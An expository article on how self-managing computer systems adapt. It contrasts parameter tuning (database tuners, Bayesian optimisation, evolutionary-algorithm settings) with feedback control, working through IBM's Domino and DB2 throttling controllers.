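# Perception–reasoning–action loops in self-managing computer systems: adaptation as control rather than parameter tuning

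## What it means for a running system to adapt itself

A self-adapting computer system changes its own configuration or behaviour while it runs, in response to what it measures. For example, a web server might admit fewer visitors when memory runs short, and a factory controller might slow the line when a sensor becomes erratic. Engineers build such systems because conditions keep changing after installation, and paying a person to watch every machine would be too expensive.

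The managed system is the running system that needs looking after. Its settings are values that a person or program can change while it runs, such as a limit on simultaneous connections. Its signals are measurements of the system or its surroundings, such as the time it takes to answer a request. Large systems have many of both. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) of IBM wrote that a database system may have hundreds of tunable parameters, that few people know how to set them, and that tuning one large subsystem can have unexpected effects on everything connected to it. They proposed having a software component, the autonomic manager, manage the system by running a loop that engineers now call MAPE-K.

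### The thermostat

A thermostat set to 68°F measures a room at 64°F, compares the two numbers and switches on the furnace, which raises the next reading. Kubernetes' *Controllers*, part of the manual for a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines, uses this example to explain how its software works. The 68 degrees is the "desired state" and the reading is the "current state". A controller is an endless loop that moves the current state towards the desired one. If an operator declares that a job should be finished, a controller keeps starting programs until it is. The developers accept that a busy cluster may never reach a stable state, which doesn't matter to them as long as the controllers keep running and can make useful changes.

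The thermostat works by feedback, which a control-engineering text from Caltech defines as an interaction in which two or more changing systems each influence the other. The furnace changes the room's temperature, and the room's temperature switches the furnace on or off. If the furnace ran on a timer instead, the owner might find by experiment that forty minutes each morning suits an average January day. But the timer would do badly when someone left a window open, because it doesn't measure the room's temperature. In the standard terms, given in Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback*, the timer is open-loop control and the thermostat is closed-loop control.

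Feedback can also make things worse. When a web server runs out of memory, it starts moving data to disk, which slows every response. According to the Apache manual, impatient users then press stop and reload, and each reload adds to the load that caused the delay. This is positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. Engineers call a failure that grows this way a cascading failure, the subject of Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*.

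Two refinements of the thermostat recur throughout the subject. The first is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds to enter and leave a condition. A real thermostat set to 68 degrees might turn the furnace on at 67 and off at 69, so that the furnace does not switch on and off with every draught. The second is a loop that changes the goal of another loop. In Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents, Multi-Agent Systems, & Cybernetics* (2024), a set of slides on control loops, a user who finds 68 degrees too cold runs such a loop by turning the dial to 70. A program in the user's place is a supervisor, a decision layer that works out what condition the whole system is in and selects the rule, controller or action that applies.

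### A web service, and two ways to adjust it

A web service is a program that answers requests from browsers and other programs. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends watching four signals: latency (the time a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (the rate of requests that fail) and saturation (how full the most constrained resource is). Any one of them can be misleading. For example, a server that has lost its database may return error messages very quickly, so average latency looks healthy while nobody gets an answer. An average of 100 milliseconds at 1,000 requests per second can also hide one request in a hundred that takes five seconds.

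Now take one setting, the connection limit. In the Apache web server its traditional name is MaxClients, and it caps the number of worker processes answering requests at once. The guide Apache's *Performance Scaling* has a formula for it:

$$\text{MaxClients} = \frac{\text{total memory} - \text{memory for the operating system} - \text{memory for other programs}}{\text{memory per worker process}}$$

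Suppose a machine has 16,000 megabytes of memory, the operating system takes 1,500, other programs take 2,500, and each worker needs 60. The remaining 12,000 megabytes allow a limit of 12,000 / 60 = 200 workers. The memory per worker is the hardest figure to determine because it depends on what the site does. Apache's guide recommends generating a typical test load and seeing how large the processes grow. It describes the result as "not an exact science" and recommends a low limit when in doubt. If the limit is too high, the machine runs out of memory and slows down sharply, while a limit that is too low makes requests queue even though memory is free.

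Parameter tuning means looking for values of a system's settings that score well on some measure. An administrator can do it once with a calculator, or a program can run a search algorithm every night.

Then latency triples. The limit of 200 was right for the typical load, and it may still be right. Whether to change it depends on why the service has slowed, which latency alone does not reveal. Google's engineers give overloaded processors and an Ethernet cable crimped under a rack as two possible causes of slow responses. For requests that depend on a database, they want the database's speed measured both from the web server and from inside the database. Otherwise, an engineer cannot tell whether the database is slow or the network between it and the web server is bad.

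Read together, the signals narrow the possibilities. The table is an invented illustration of how someone might write the reading down.

| Signals, taken together | Probable operating state | Action that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, low latency, memory half full | Normal | Leave everything alone |
| Traffic and latency up, processors and memory nearly full | Overloaded | Give cheaper answers, send some requests elsewhere |
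| Latency and errors up, ordinary traffic, web server half idle | Degraded by a fault behind the web server | Admit fewer requests that need the database, call an engineer |
| Latency and errors falling after either kind of trouble | Recovering | Restore full service in steps |

An operating state is a named condition of the whole system, inferred from several signals. Latency is high in both of the middle rows. A rule that raised the connection limit whenever latency rose would make the overloaded server run out of memory, and in the other case it would add to the requests waiting on a database that already can't keep up.

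The actions in the overloaded row are ordinary practice. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*, a chapter from the same Google handbook, describes several. A search service can search only a small part of its collection, or use a local copy that is slightly out of date. Under extreme load, it may only be able to return errors. To prevent this, a balancer can limit each datacentre's traffic to what it can process, so that a site with 100 tasks, each able to handle 500 requests per second, never receives more than 50,000 requests per second. Such decisions cannot wait for the next tuning run. In a case from O'Reilly's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a correctly configured cluster is handling 1,000 requests per second when another cluster fails, and the extra traffic raises its load to 1,200, more than it can handle.

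Control means repeatedly choosing the next action from what one observes, so that the system stays in a wanted condition or returns to it. It differs from tuning in how a change comes about. Tuning produces a value that did well under some set of loads, while control design produces a rule for choosing each action from the latest observations. Both can change the same setting. In the overloaded row, for example, a supervisor could lower the connection limit from 200 to 150, and a tuning program might have arrived at 150 too. A control rule also contains numbers of its own, such as the threshold for "nearly full", and someone has to tune those.

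A practical objection to tables like the one above is that they go out of date whenever the system they describe changes. Google's engineers report only limited success with complex rules in which one condition depends on another. They seldom write rules of the form "if the database is slow, send this warning, otherwise send that one", because their infrastructure changes too steadily for such rules to stay true. They were writing about warnings to human staff, where a false alarm can disturb someone's sleep, but the same problem applies to automatic action.

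### Perceiving, reasoning and acting

The cycle predates web services. In *An Architecture for Adaptive Intelligent Systems*, Hayes-Roth (1993) described intelligent agents as continuously perceiving, reasoning and acting, so that "perception informs reasoning and reasoning guides action". Her example was Guardian, an experimental program for monitoring intensive-care patients, where equipment may sense a hundred variables several times a second. When the patient was stable, Guardian divided its monitoring across all the data. When blood pressure dropped in one simulated episode, the program added a plan to respond, lowered the priority of general monitoring, and filtered the incoming data more heavily, so its reasoning also changed its perception. Hayes-Roth also allowed perception to trigger action directly, as a reflex.

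Roboticists had already found problems with running the three steps in a single pass. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) recounts that sense-plan-act was the dominant design for mobile robots until about 1985. The sensing system turned raw sonar or camera data into a world model, the planner used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and the execution system turned the plan into movements. Information flowed only one way, and planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. If a step had an unexpected outcome, the robot carried on with the remaining steps in a situation they were never meant for, and Gat mentions researchers chasing robots to reach the emergency stop button.

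The first reaction was to abandon planning. Rodney Brooks's Subsumption architecture of 1986 connected sensors to motors through layers of small, simple machines that stored almost no picture of the world. These robots moved fast and avoided collisions well, but the approach seemed to reach its limit with Herbert, a robot built to fetch soda cans, for which no flawless fetch is recorded. Several groups then independently developed architectures with three layers running at once: a controller made of fast feedback loops, a slow planner, and a sequencer between them that selects which behaviour the controller should run at a given moment. Gat's requirements for the controller are close to what people now ask of self-managing software. Each pass must finish within a fixed time, and the code must be able to detect its own failures so that the layers above can respond.

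AI textbooks have a more abstract version. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. What it perceives at one instant is a percept. The simplest agent matches the current percept against condition-action rules: if the car in front is braking, brake. That fails when one percept is not enough, as when a single video frame does not show whether the red lights ahead have just come on. A model-based agent therefore keeps an internal state $s$, which it updates at each step $t$ from the old state, its own last action $a$ and the new percept $p$, and only then looks up what to do:

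$$s_t = U(s_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, p_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t)$$

Here $U$ is the updating procedure, which contains the agent's knowledge of how the world behaves, and $\pi$ is the policy, the rule for what to do in each state. Even the thermostat with hysteresis needs this form, because the temperature reading alone doesn't determine what it should do. At 68 degrees, it should keep heating if it was heating and stay off if it was off.

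The equations also show what each step must supply to the next. Perception must deliver readings recent enough to describe the present. Reasoning must turn them into a state that the policy covers, and then into an action that the system can carry out. The action must have an effect that the sensors can detect, or the loop is open again. The logic is deterministic if the same state, action and percept always lead to the same result. It is bounded if it can choose only from a fixed set or range of actions, within a fixed time.

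### The thesis, and where the views part

Recent work on federated learning in industrial networks compactly states the claim that this kind of loop is the right way to build adaptation. Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays on the devices that collected it. A server sends the current model to the devices, such as machine controllers in forty factories. Each device trains the model a little on its own data and returns only the resulting changes, which the server combines before starting another round. The server never receives the data, so it has to judge each device by its updates. A faulty sensor or a saboteur can spoil the shared model, so many schemes give every device a trust score and exclude those below a threshold. The training job is the managed system here, and the threshold is one of its settings.

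Shepherd, Dagiuklas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trust Coordination for Federated Learning through Adaptive Thresholding*, object that even schemes that adjust the threshold treat adaptation as "a parameter tuning problem rather than a control problem". Such schemes react to one metric at a time and may respond to a passing disturbance as they would to a lasting fault. In the alternative they proposed in March 2026, signals are "jointly observed, interpreted to infer an operating state", and the system selects a control action to suit that state. They say lightweight designs of this kind emphasise "determinism, interpretability, and bounded decision logic", citing *Agentic AI: The age of reasoning*, a 2025 review by Ume Nisa and colleagues. They consider these qualities a good match for industrial and safety-critical systems, but they cite nothing for this and had not yet run experiments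 on their own design.

Five views of how to build adaptation compete with this thesis or feed into it:

1. Adaptation is a search for good settings, and better search is what it needs.
2. Adaptation is feedback control in the engineer's sense, with a mathematical model of how the managed system responds.
3. Adaptation is management from goals, using the MAPE-K loop and a model of the system.
4. Adaptation is the work of a small supervisor that infers an operating state and picks the action that fits. This is where Shepherd and colleagues stand.
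5. Adaptation can be left to a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model reads the observations and chooses each next action.

People who hold these views disagree about whether reading signals together works better than reacting to each one separately. They also disagree about whether a safety-critical system needs deterministic decision logic, or whether it can use a planner that isn't fully predictable as long as a simple, trusted monitor can overrule it. Stability is a concern for all five views, because a loop that is stable alone may become unstable when it switches between modes, learns, or shares a system with other loops.

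## The first view: adaptation as the search for good settings

A database tuner is a program that tries out configurations, measures how fast the database runs under each, and returns the best one it found. People who hold the first view think most adaptation problems need only this kind of search. In their view, a system runs badly because its settings don't suit its workload, and a better search will find settings that do.

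The problem has a compact mathematical form. Let $x$ be a vector with one value for each setting, $X$ the set of configurations the system accepts, and $w$ a workload, meaning the mix of requests the system must serve. Let $f(x, w)$ be a score, such as transactions completed per second. The tuner looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim W}\,[f(x, w)]$$

where $W$ describes how often each workload occurs and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over them. Many database tuners simplify this by replaying a single target workload, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do in *WAter*. Nobody has a formula for $f$, so the only way to learn its value at some $x$ is to run the workload and see.

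Searching for good settings by running trials is slow. Wang and colleagues count 346 settings in one version of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. One of these, the memory reserved for caching data, can range from 0.125 megabytes to 8,192 gigabytes. In one of their experiments, the 22 queries of a standard benchmark took ten minutes to run, so 100 trials took about 17 hours. A tuner therefore has to search an enormous space with only a few hundred measurements.

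### How a tuner picks its next trial

Early products didn't search for good settings. *A DB2 That Manages Itself?* (Lohman, 2004) describes an advisor that IBM shipped with its DB2 database in 2002. The advisor asked the administrator seven questions, such as how much memory the database could have, and calculated about 36 of DB2's nearly 150 settings from equations that performance experts had written.

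Modern tuners put measurements in place of the experts' equations. Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis (2025), in *TUNA*, describe the loop that most of them share:

1. Run the workload under a few randomly chosen configurations and record the scores.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the results. This is a cheap statistical stand-in for $f$ that gives, for any untried configuration, a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
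3. Rank the untried configurations with an acquisition function, which weighs a high prediction against high uncertainty, and pick the top one.
4. Run the workload under that configuration for a fixed period, add the score to the catalogue, and refit the surrogate.
5. Repeat until the time or the number of trials runs out, then return the best configuration in the catalogue.

This is Bayesian optimisation. A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best score so far, counting a worse result as zero:

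$$EI(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\max(0,\; f(x) - f_{\text{best}})]$$

Suppose the best configuration so far completes 1,000 transactions per second. The surrogate predicts 1,010 for configuration A with a standard deviation of 5, and 980 for configuration B with a standard deviation of 100. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 10 for A and 31 for B. The tuner tries B because it might be much better than the current best, even though it will probably be worse.

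Recent work mostly shortens the trials or wastes fewer of them. In most trials, Wang and colleagues run only a small subset of the queries, which they keep revising, and they test only the promising configurations on the full workload. They found the best configurations 4.2 times faster on average than the tuners they compared against, with up to 16.2% better final performance.

*CATune* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) aims to avoid invalid tuning trials. In a preliminary test with 46 PostgreSQL settings, about 35% of trials crashed the database. Some configurations are invalid because they break rules about which settings must be smaller than others. For example, the number of connections reserved for administrators must be smaller than the total connection limit. Manuals state many such rules, so Lan and colleagues used a language model to extract them, then searched only the configurations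 that obey them. Their tuner matched the ordinary tuner's best result up to 12.5 times faster and raised throughput by up to 63.37%. When prompted directly, the language model also invented rules, two of which made tuning measurably less efficient, so they added checks that drop doubtful rules.

Other tuners use language models to mine manuals for good starting values. *PLRTune* (2026) objects that tuning from text alone is limited to the settings and ranges the text mentions. *A Case for Agentic Tuning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the text is often out of date. Its language-model agent gets procedures for deciding which settings to test for sensitivity, which to vary together, and what to measure, rather than recommended values. In 30 trials the agent beat two leading tuners by up to 35.2%, and the share of trials that ran successfully rose from 68% to 100%. Most of these figures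 are the largest gap in any test, so a typical user should expect smaller gains.

### Why its holders prefer it

The crash rate is an argument for this view, because a search that breaks the database in a third of its trials is tolerable on a test machine but not on a live one. Freischuetz and colleagues say that support teams and customers generally prefer to start with offline tuning, which runs its trials on separate test machines. Staff can then schedule, watch and undo the result like any other configuration change. Tuners that learn on the live system can change only settings that don't require a restart, and must change them cautiously. They also can't run the same workload twice, and their choices are harder to explain to a customer.

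A fixed configuration is also easy to review. An engineer can read all of it, test it under load for a week, and know that the same values will be in force next month. The settings cannot oscillate, because no measurement changes them, but the system around them can still become unstable, as when users reload slow pages on an Apache server and add to its load.

The value of testing depends on whether the test machine behaves like the one used in deployment. Freischuetz and colleagues found that as many as 63.3% of the configurations ranked best during tuning could lose 30% or more of their performance in deployment. Some configurations make the software take different paths through its code on different machines, which a tuner that uses a single machine can't detect. Noise also slows the search. With 5% random error in the measurements, a tuner needed 100 trials to match the result it otherwise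 reached in 40. The researchers tested promising configurations on several machines and discarded the erratic ones, which cut the running time of a Microsoft production workload by a factor of 1.88 compared with ordinary tuning. This method improves the search for good settings, so it remains within the first view.

### Tuning before the run, control during it

Researchers in evolutionary computation distinguished tuning from control early, because their programs go through obvious phases. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes randomly altered copies, and keeps the better ones. One of its settings is the mutation step size $\sigma$, the typical size of an alteration. Large steps help at the start, when the program is far from a good solution, and small ones help at the end.

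In *Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Eiben, Hinterding and Michalewicz (1999) use "parameter tuning" for finding good values before a run and keeping them fixed, and "parameter control" for changing them during the run. They divide control into three kinds.

- **Deterministic** control follows a schedule that ignores how the search is going. With $t$ the current generation and $T$ the last, $\sigma(t) = 1 - 0.9\,t/T$ shrinks the step from 1 to 0.1.
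- **Adaptive** control uses feedback. Under the one-fifth rule, the program measures what share of recent alterations improved on their parent. If the share is above 1/5 it divides $\sigma$ by a constant $c$ slightly below 1, which enlarges the step, and if the share is below 1/5 it multiplies by $c$.
- **Self-adaptive** control writes $\sigma$ into each candidate solution, where it mutates along with everything else. Candidates with a useful step size tend to have better offspring, so good values spread.

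Eiben and colleagues used "deterministic" to mean only that the schedule takes no input from the search, like the furnace on a timer in the thermostat example. In the ordinary sense, the one-fifth rule is deterministic too, since the same measurements always produce the same step. Eiben and colleagues admitted that the word was imperfect and suggested "fixed" as an alternative.

They thought that any fixed value was probably wrong for part of the run. They conceded that finding the best schedule may be harder than finding the best constant, but argued that in practice a mediocre schedule often beats a mediocre constant. They also found a problem with self-adaptation. If each candidate carries the weight of its own penalty for breaking a constraint, evolution can improve the candidate's score by lowering the weight while the constraint stays broken. The step size doesn't have this problem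 because it doesn't enter the score.

### Settings as a sequence of decisions

Dynamic algorithm configuration takes up the same distinction and has a computer learn the control rule from data. Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, give the first full account of it. Let $c$ be the cost of solving problem $i$, such as the running time. Static configuration looks for one vector $x$, and dynamic configuration looks for a policy $\pi$ that chooses the settings afresh from the current state $s_t$:

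$$x^* = \arg\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_i\,[c(x, i)], \qquad \pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_i\,[c(\pi, i)] \quad \text{with } x_t = \pi(s_t, i)$$

The second problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of choosing actions one after another. At each step the controller sees a state, picks settings, receives a reward, and moves to a new state whose probability depends on the old state and the chosen settings. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) lists two preconditions: the program must accept new settings while it runs, and it must report enough about its state. DB2 once did not meet the first. According to Lohman, its settings took effect only after a restart until IBM made many of them changeable while it was running, which he calls a prerequisite for automatic tuning.

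A constant setting is a policy that ignores the state, so the best policy can never be worse than the best constant. Mathematicians have proved that it is much better in at least one case, a particular genetic algorithm solving a task called OneMax. The task is to find a hidden string of $n$ bits when the only feedback is how many bits are right. No fixed population size gives this algorithm an average running time proportional to $n$, but a size that changes with the number of correct bits can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that works, $\lambda = \sqrt{n/(n - f)}$, where $\lambda$ is the population size and $f$ is the number of correct bits. With 1,000 bits, the formula gives a population of 1 or 2 when half the bits are right, 10 when ten are wrong, and about 32 when one is wrong.

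Such a rule can be hard to learn. Even on this simple task, one of the two standard learning methods that Nguyen and colleagues tried never found an effective policy, however they adjusted it, and the other needed changes to its reward. The group has since had more success with four settings at once. In *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best learned controller for 500 bits needed about 4.8 evaluations per bit, compared with 6.5 for the formula. The group then reduced the learned behaviour to short equations, which a person can read and check much like a fixed configuration.

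Experiments on more practical programs have had mixed results. Adriaensen and colleagues repeated a test from *Learning Heuristic Selection with Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2020) on a planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The program estimates its distance from the goal with one of four formulas, and the controller could switch formulas at every step. They trained the controller five times for each type of problem and tested it on 100 new problems, with five minutes for each. On Barman, a bartending puzzle, it solved 81.7 on average, while the best single formula solved 66. Choosing the ideal formula separately for each problem would have solved only 67, so the gain came from switching partway through. On VisitAll, where the planner must visit every cell of a grid, the controller solved 58.6 on average and the best single formula solved 60.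 The five training runs ranged from 56.1 to 61, so the controller did about as well as the best formula, but training it gave no benefit.

They got a similar split with the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction in a neural network's training. The controller was a formula with five numbers chosen by an ordinary static tuner, so the first view's methods can also be used to set up a control rule. It was trained on small sets of handwritten digits, and on the full set it clearly beat the best constant rate. On colour photographs, with a different network and longer runs, it matched or beat the best constant rate for the first 1,000 steps but finished behind it. Static tuning of the rate also did better when the search was limited to fewer than roughly 1,000 evaluations, because most randomly chosen controllers made the training diverge.

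### When one configuration is enough

Tuning suffices if some single configuration is good enough for every workload that the system will meet. With $\varepsilon$ as the loss that the owner will tolerate, there has to be an $x$ such that

$$f(x, w) \ge (1 - \varepsilon)\,\max_{x'} f(x', w) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ that occurs}$$

A fixed setting is good enough more often than enthusiasts for control might expect. *Beyond Static Policies* (Zhang, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) simulated a processor with eight combinations of methods for fetching and keeping data, over 490 stretches of program execution. On average, the best fixed combination ran only 1.54% slower than perfect switching among the eight. Ideal switching between two combinations would have cut the loss to 0.11%. The study did not build a switching mechanism, so 1.54% is the upper limit on the average gain from a real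 one, and its mistakes and delays would reduce that gain. For most owners, this would be too little to justify switching. However, in 23 stretches (4.69%), the fixed combination lost more than 10%.

A fixed configuration works less well for databases. Lin and colleagues found a PostgreSQL configuration that raised throughput by 35.2% on a read-heavy workload, lowered it by 4.3% on a write-heavy one, and made long analytical queries up to 18.6% worse. "Every $w$ that occurs" also includes failures, and trials on a healthy test machine don't show which connection limit suits a web server whose database has just failed. According to *L2T-Tune* (2025), a search-based tuner typically has to start again when the environment changes. At ten minutes a trial, the failure may be over before the search finishes.

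One PostgreSQL setting is enough to show how the condition fails. The setting `random_page_cost` is the database's estimate of how expensive it is to read from a random place on the disk. Its default of 4.0 dates from spinning disks. On machines with solid-state disks, Lin and colleagues found that lowering it to 1.0 multiplied write-heavy throughput by 1.4 but cut read-heavy throughput by 24%. Suppose, for illustration, that a database spends half its hours on each kind of work. Relative to the default, its throughput is:

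| Choice | Write-heavy hours | Read-heavy hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.76 | 1.08 |
| 1.0 when writing, 4.0 when reading | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

A tuner choosing between the two constants would correctly pick 1.0, which gains 8% on average but makes the database 24% slower for half the day. If the owner has promised users at least 90% of the default speed, only 4.0 is acceptable and tuning gains nothing. Switching between the two settings gains 20% and keeps the promise, provided the system can detect which kind of hour it is. If it misjudges a fraction $e$ of the hours, equally often in both directions, the average speed falls to $1.20 - 0.32e$ times the default. Switching is therefore worse on average than leaving the setting at 1.0 if the system misjudges more than three hours in eight.

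## The second view: adaptation as feedback control with a mathematical model

A tuner's surrogate model predicts how a configuration will score after the system has run under it for a while, whereas a control engineer's model predicts how far a measurement will move after a setting changes and how long the move will take. Aircraft and chemical-plant designers use control models to predict how a feedback rule will behave before they switch it on. In the early 2000s, Joseph Hellerstein, Yixin Diao and Sujay Parekh of IBM, with Dawn Tilbury, a mechanical engineer at the University of Michigan, began doing the same for commercial software. Software developers already built feedback loops, but Hellerstein wrote in *Challenges in Control Engineering of Computing Systems* (2004) that hardly any of them analysed how a system would respond to a disturbance.

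### What the designers want from a loop

*A Control Theory Foundation for Self-Managing Computing Systems* (Diao, Hellerstein and colleagues, 2005) introduces the vocabulary with an example of three web servers that share the work of one site. The owner wants each to run at 66% of its processor capacity, so that if one fails the other two can absorb its load. The 66% is the setpoint, the value that the measured signal should have. The control error is the setpoint minus the measurement, so a server running at 50% has an error of 16 percentage points. The controller uses the present and past errors to calculate a new setting, in this case the connection limit. A disturbance is any outside change that alters how the setting affects the signal, such as a virus scan or a shift from simple pages to pages that need computation.

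The IBM group designed for four properties. A loop is stable if bounded inputs produce bounded outputs. No real measurement can grow forever, so in practice an unstable loop swings between extremes. Diao and colleagues show an Apache server whose processor use oscillated more and more widely after they turned on a badly designed controller. A loop is accurate if the measurement converges to the setpoint, and any remaining gap is the steady-state error. The settling time is how long the measurement takes to get close to its final value, usually within 2%. Overshoot is how far the measurement goes past that value before settling, which matters near a limit such as a buffer's capacity.

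In one illustration, the setpoint jumps from 0 to 2, and the measurement rises to 3.95 before settling at 3 after nine steps. The loop is stable but inaccurate, with a steady-state error of −1. Its overshoot is (3.95 − 3)/3, or 32%.

### An email server, worked through

Early versions of Lotus Domino, IBM's email server, could run into trouble when they processed too many requests at once. Domino had no setting to limit the number of requests in progress, so administrators used MaxUsers, which limits how many people can be connected. They had to keep adjusting it by hand, because at lunchtime many people are connected but few are doing anything, while at busy times nearly every connected user has a request running (Hellerstein, Diao and Parekh, *Applying Control Theory to Computing Systems*, 2004).

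The group ran an email workload, varied MaxUsers, and fitted an equation to the one-minute averages. Let $y(k)$ be the number of requests in progress at step $k$ and $u(k)$ the value of MaxUsers, both measured as distances from a normal operating point:

$$y(k+1) = 0.43\,y(k) + 0.47\,u(k)$$

If $u$ stays constant, $y$ stops changing when $y = 0.43y + 0.47u$, which gives $y = 0.82u$. The steady-state gain is 0.82, so raising MaxUsers by 100 eventually adds 82 requests. The pole, 0.43, determines how quickly this happens. After a change in MaxUsers, the gap between $y$ and its new steady-state value shrinks to 43% of its previous size at each step. Since $\ln(0.02)$ is close to −4, the gap falls below 2% of its initial value after about $-4/\ln(0.43)$, or 5 steps.

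Now add a controller. The group chose an integral controller, which changes the setting at each step in proportion to the error:

$$u(k) = u(k-1) + K\,e(k), \qquad e(k) = r - y(k)$$

Here $r$ is the setpoint and $K$ is the controller's gain, which the designer must choose. MaxUsers stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the loop settles, it settles at the setpoint.

To find out whether it settles, write the server's equation for two successive steps and subtract one from the other:

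$$y(k+1) - y(k) = 0.43\,[y(k) - y(k-1)] + 0.47\,[u(k) - u(k-1)]$$

The controller's rule makes the last bracket equal to $K[r - y(k)]$. Let $d(k) = y(k) - r$ be the distance from the setpoint. Substituting and collecting terms gives

$$d(k+1) = (1.43 - 0.47K)\,d(k) - 0.43\,d(k-1)$$

Trying a solution of the form $d(k) = z^k$ turns this into a quadratic:

$$z^2 - (1.43 - 0.47K)\,z + 0.43 = 0$$

The distance from the setpoint is a combination of powers of the two roots. It shrinks to zero if both roots have magnitude less than 1, and the root with the larger magnitude determines how fast. Negative or complex roots make the measurement swing from one side of the setpoint to the other. The table shows what the equation predicts when an administrator raises the setpoint from 15 requests to 25.

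| $K$ | Roots | Next three readings | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 and 0.47 | 15.5, 16.1, 16.8 | Settles after 43 steps, no overshoot |
| 0.25 | Both close to 0.66 | 16.2, 17.7, 19.2 | Settles after 14 steps, no overshoot |
| 1 | Complex pair of size 0.66 | 19.7, 24.2, 26.5 | Peaks at 26.8, settles after 10 steps |
| 7 | −0.27 and −1.59 | 47.9, −13.3, 86.4 | Swings grow without limit |

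A server cannot have −13 requests in progress, so a real one would swing between its limits instead. Among the stable values, increasing from 0.25 to 1 saves four steps but causes an overshoot of 18% of the change. Engineers can use control theory to predict this trade-off before they change the server.

The derivation leaves out the sensor, which IBM's published loop includes, and this makes its predictions much less accurate. Domino could not report how many requests were in progress, so the group inferred the number from a log file that Domino wrote to only when a request finished. With $K = 0.1$, the equation without the sensor predicts that the loop settles in 43 steps, but Hellerstein reports that it took about 300 on the test bed. After he added an equation for the sensor, the largest root rose to 0.99 and the predicted settling time to 287 steps. The simpler equation also predicts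 stability up to a $K$ of about 6.1, but Hellerstein and colleagues found that the real loop oscillated wildly at $K = 5$ and never settled. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies to the server only as far as the equations describe the whole loop.

### A backup that must not slow the database

IBM's database developers then asked the group for help with maintenance jobs. Companies used to back up their databases at night, but a database with users around the world is in use at all hours. In a test by Diao and colleagues, a database completed about 15 transactions per second until a backup started, when throughput fell to between 25% and 50% of that rate.

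Administrators wanted to state a policy such as "maintenance may slow normal work by at most 30%" and leave the rest to the software, but DB2 had no suitable setting. Operating-system priorities govern only the processor, while a backup mostly competes for the disks. So the developers added a few lines to the backup's main loop to make it sleep for a chosen fraction of each ten-second cycle. *Throttling Utilities in the IBM DB2 Universal Database Server* (Parekh, Rose and colleagues, 2004) reports that the throughput of normal work rose almost linearly with the sleep fraction, with hardly any delay.

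Measuring the slowdown was harder, because nobody can observe how fast the database would be running without the backup. Pausing the backup every so often to check would waste time and miss sudden changes. Parekh and colleagues fitted a line to the live measurements instead:

$$y = \theta_0 - \theta_1(1 - u)$$

Here $y$ measures the database's performance and $u$ is the sleep fraction. If the backup slept all the time, $u$ would be 1 and performance would be $\theta_0$, so $\theta_0$ estimates the missing baseline. The program updates both coefficients continually and gives measurements less weight as they age. It also adds a little random variation to the sleep fraction, because it couldn't estimate the effect of a setting that never changed. Every 20 seconds, a proportional-integral (PI) controller computes a new sleep fraction from the current error and the sum of past errors.

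With a 30% limit and a steady load of 25 simulated users, Diao and colleagues measured 9.4 transactions per second during the backup against 15.1 without it, a loss of 38%. In a second test, the load jumped from ten users to 25. The loss was 36% before the jump and 19% after it, and the controller took up to ten minutes to settle. The loop kept the loss well below what an unrestrained backup causes, but it missed the target by 6 to 11 points, sometimes exceeding the limit and sometimes slowing the backup more than necessary. Parekh and colleagues attribute this partly to the model, because a straight line does not fully describe the database. The controller also could not make the backup sleep all the time, so with few users it reached the limit of how far it could slow the backup.

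IBM shipped the feature in version 8.1 of DB2 for one maintenance job at a time and extended it to several at once in version 8.2. The DB2 manual page *Utility throttling* describes a single parameter for the limit and lists backups, rebalancing and statistics collection among the jobs the feature covers.

The recipe has changed little since. Collignon, Halitim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Shared Storage Congestion Using Control Theory*, applied it to sixteen computers writing to one storage server. They rejected disk utilisation as a signal, because a disk that is 100% busy may simply be working at full speed, and measured the queue of waiting requests. Their controller limits how fast each computer may send data. They fitted the same kind of equation as IBM had for Domino, with coefficients $a$ for the queue's persistence and $b$ for the effect of the limit, and then did the algebra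 in reverse. The designer states a settling time $K_s$ and a tolerable overshoot $M_p$, and formulas turn these into the roots that the loop should have and the gains that produce them:

$$r = e^{-4T_s/K_s}, \quad \theta = \pi\frac{\ln r}{\ln M_p}, \quad K_P = \frac{a - r^2}{b}, \quad K_I = \frac{1 - 2r\cos\theta + r^2}{b}$$

$T_s$ is the time between measurements, here 0.3 seconds, and $r$ and $\theta$ are the size and angle of the pair of roots. For a settling time of six seconds, $r$ is 0.82. On real machines, the controller cut the total running time by up to 20%. The workload was synthetic, with every computer writing large files at once, and nothing else was using the storage.

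### Controllers whose gains change

A controller gain that suits one load may make the system sluggish or unstable under another, so the gains themselves need tuning. In *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems*, Diniz Caldas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the gains of a PI controller for a prototype network of medical sensors. They scored candidate gains on standard control-engineering measures, and overshoot and steady-state error were both below 3%.

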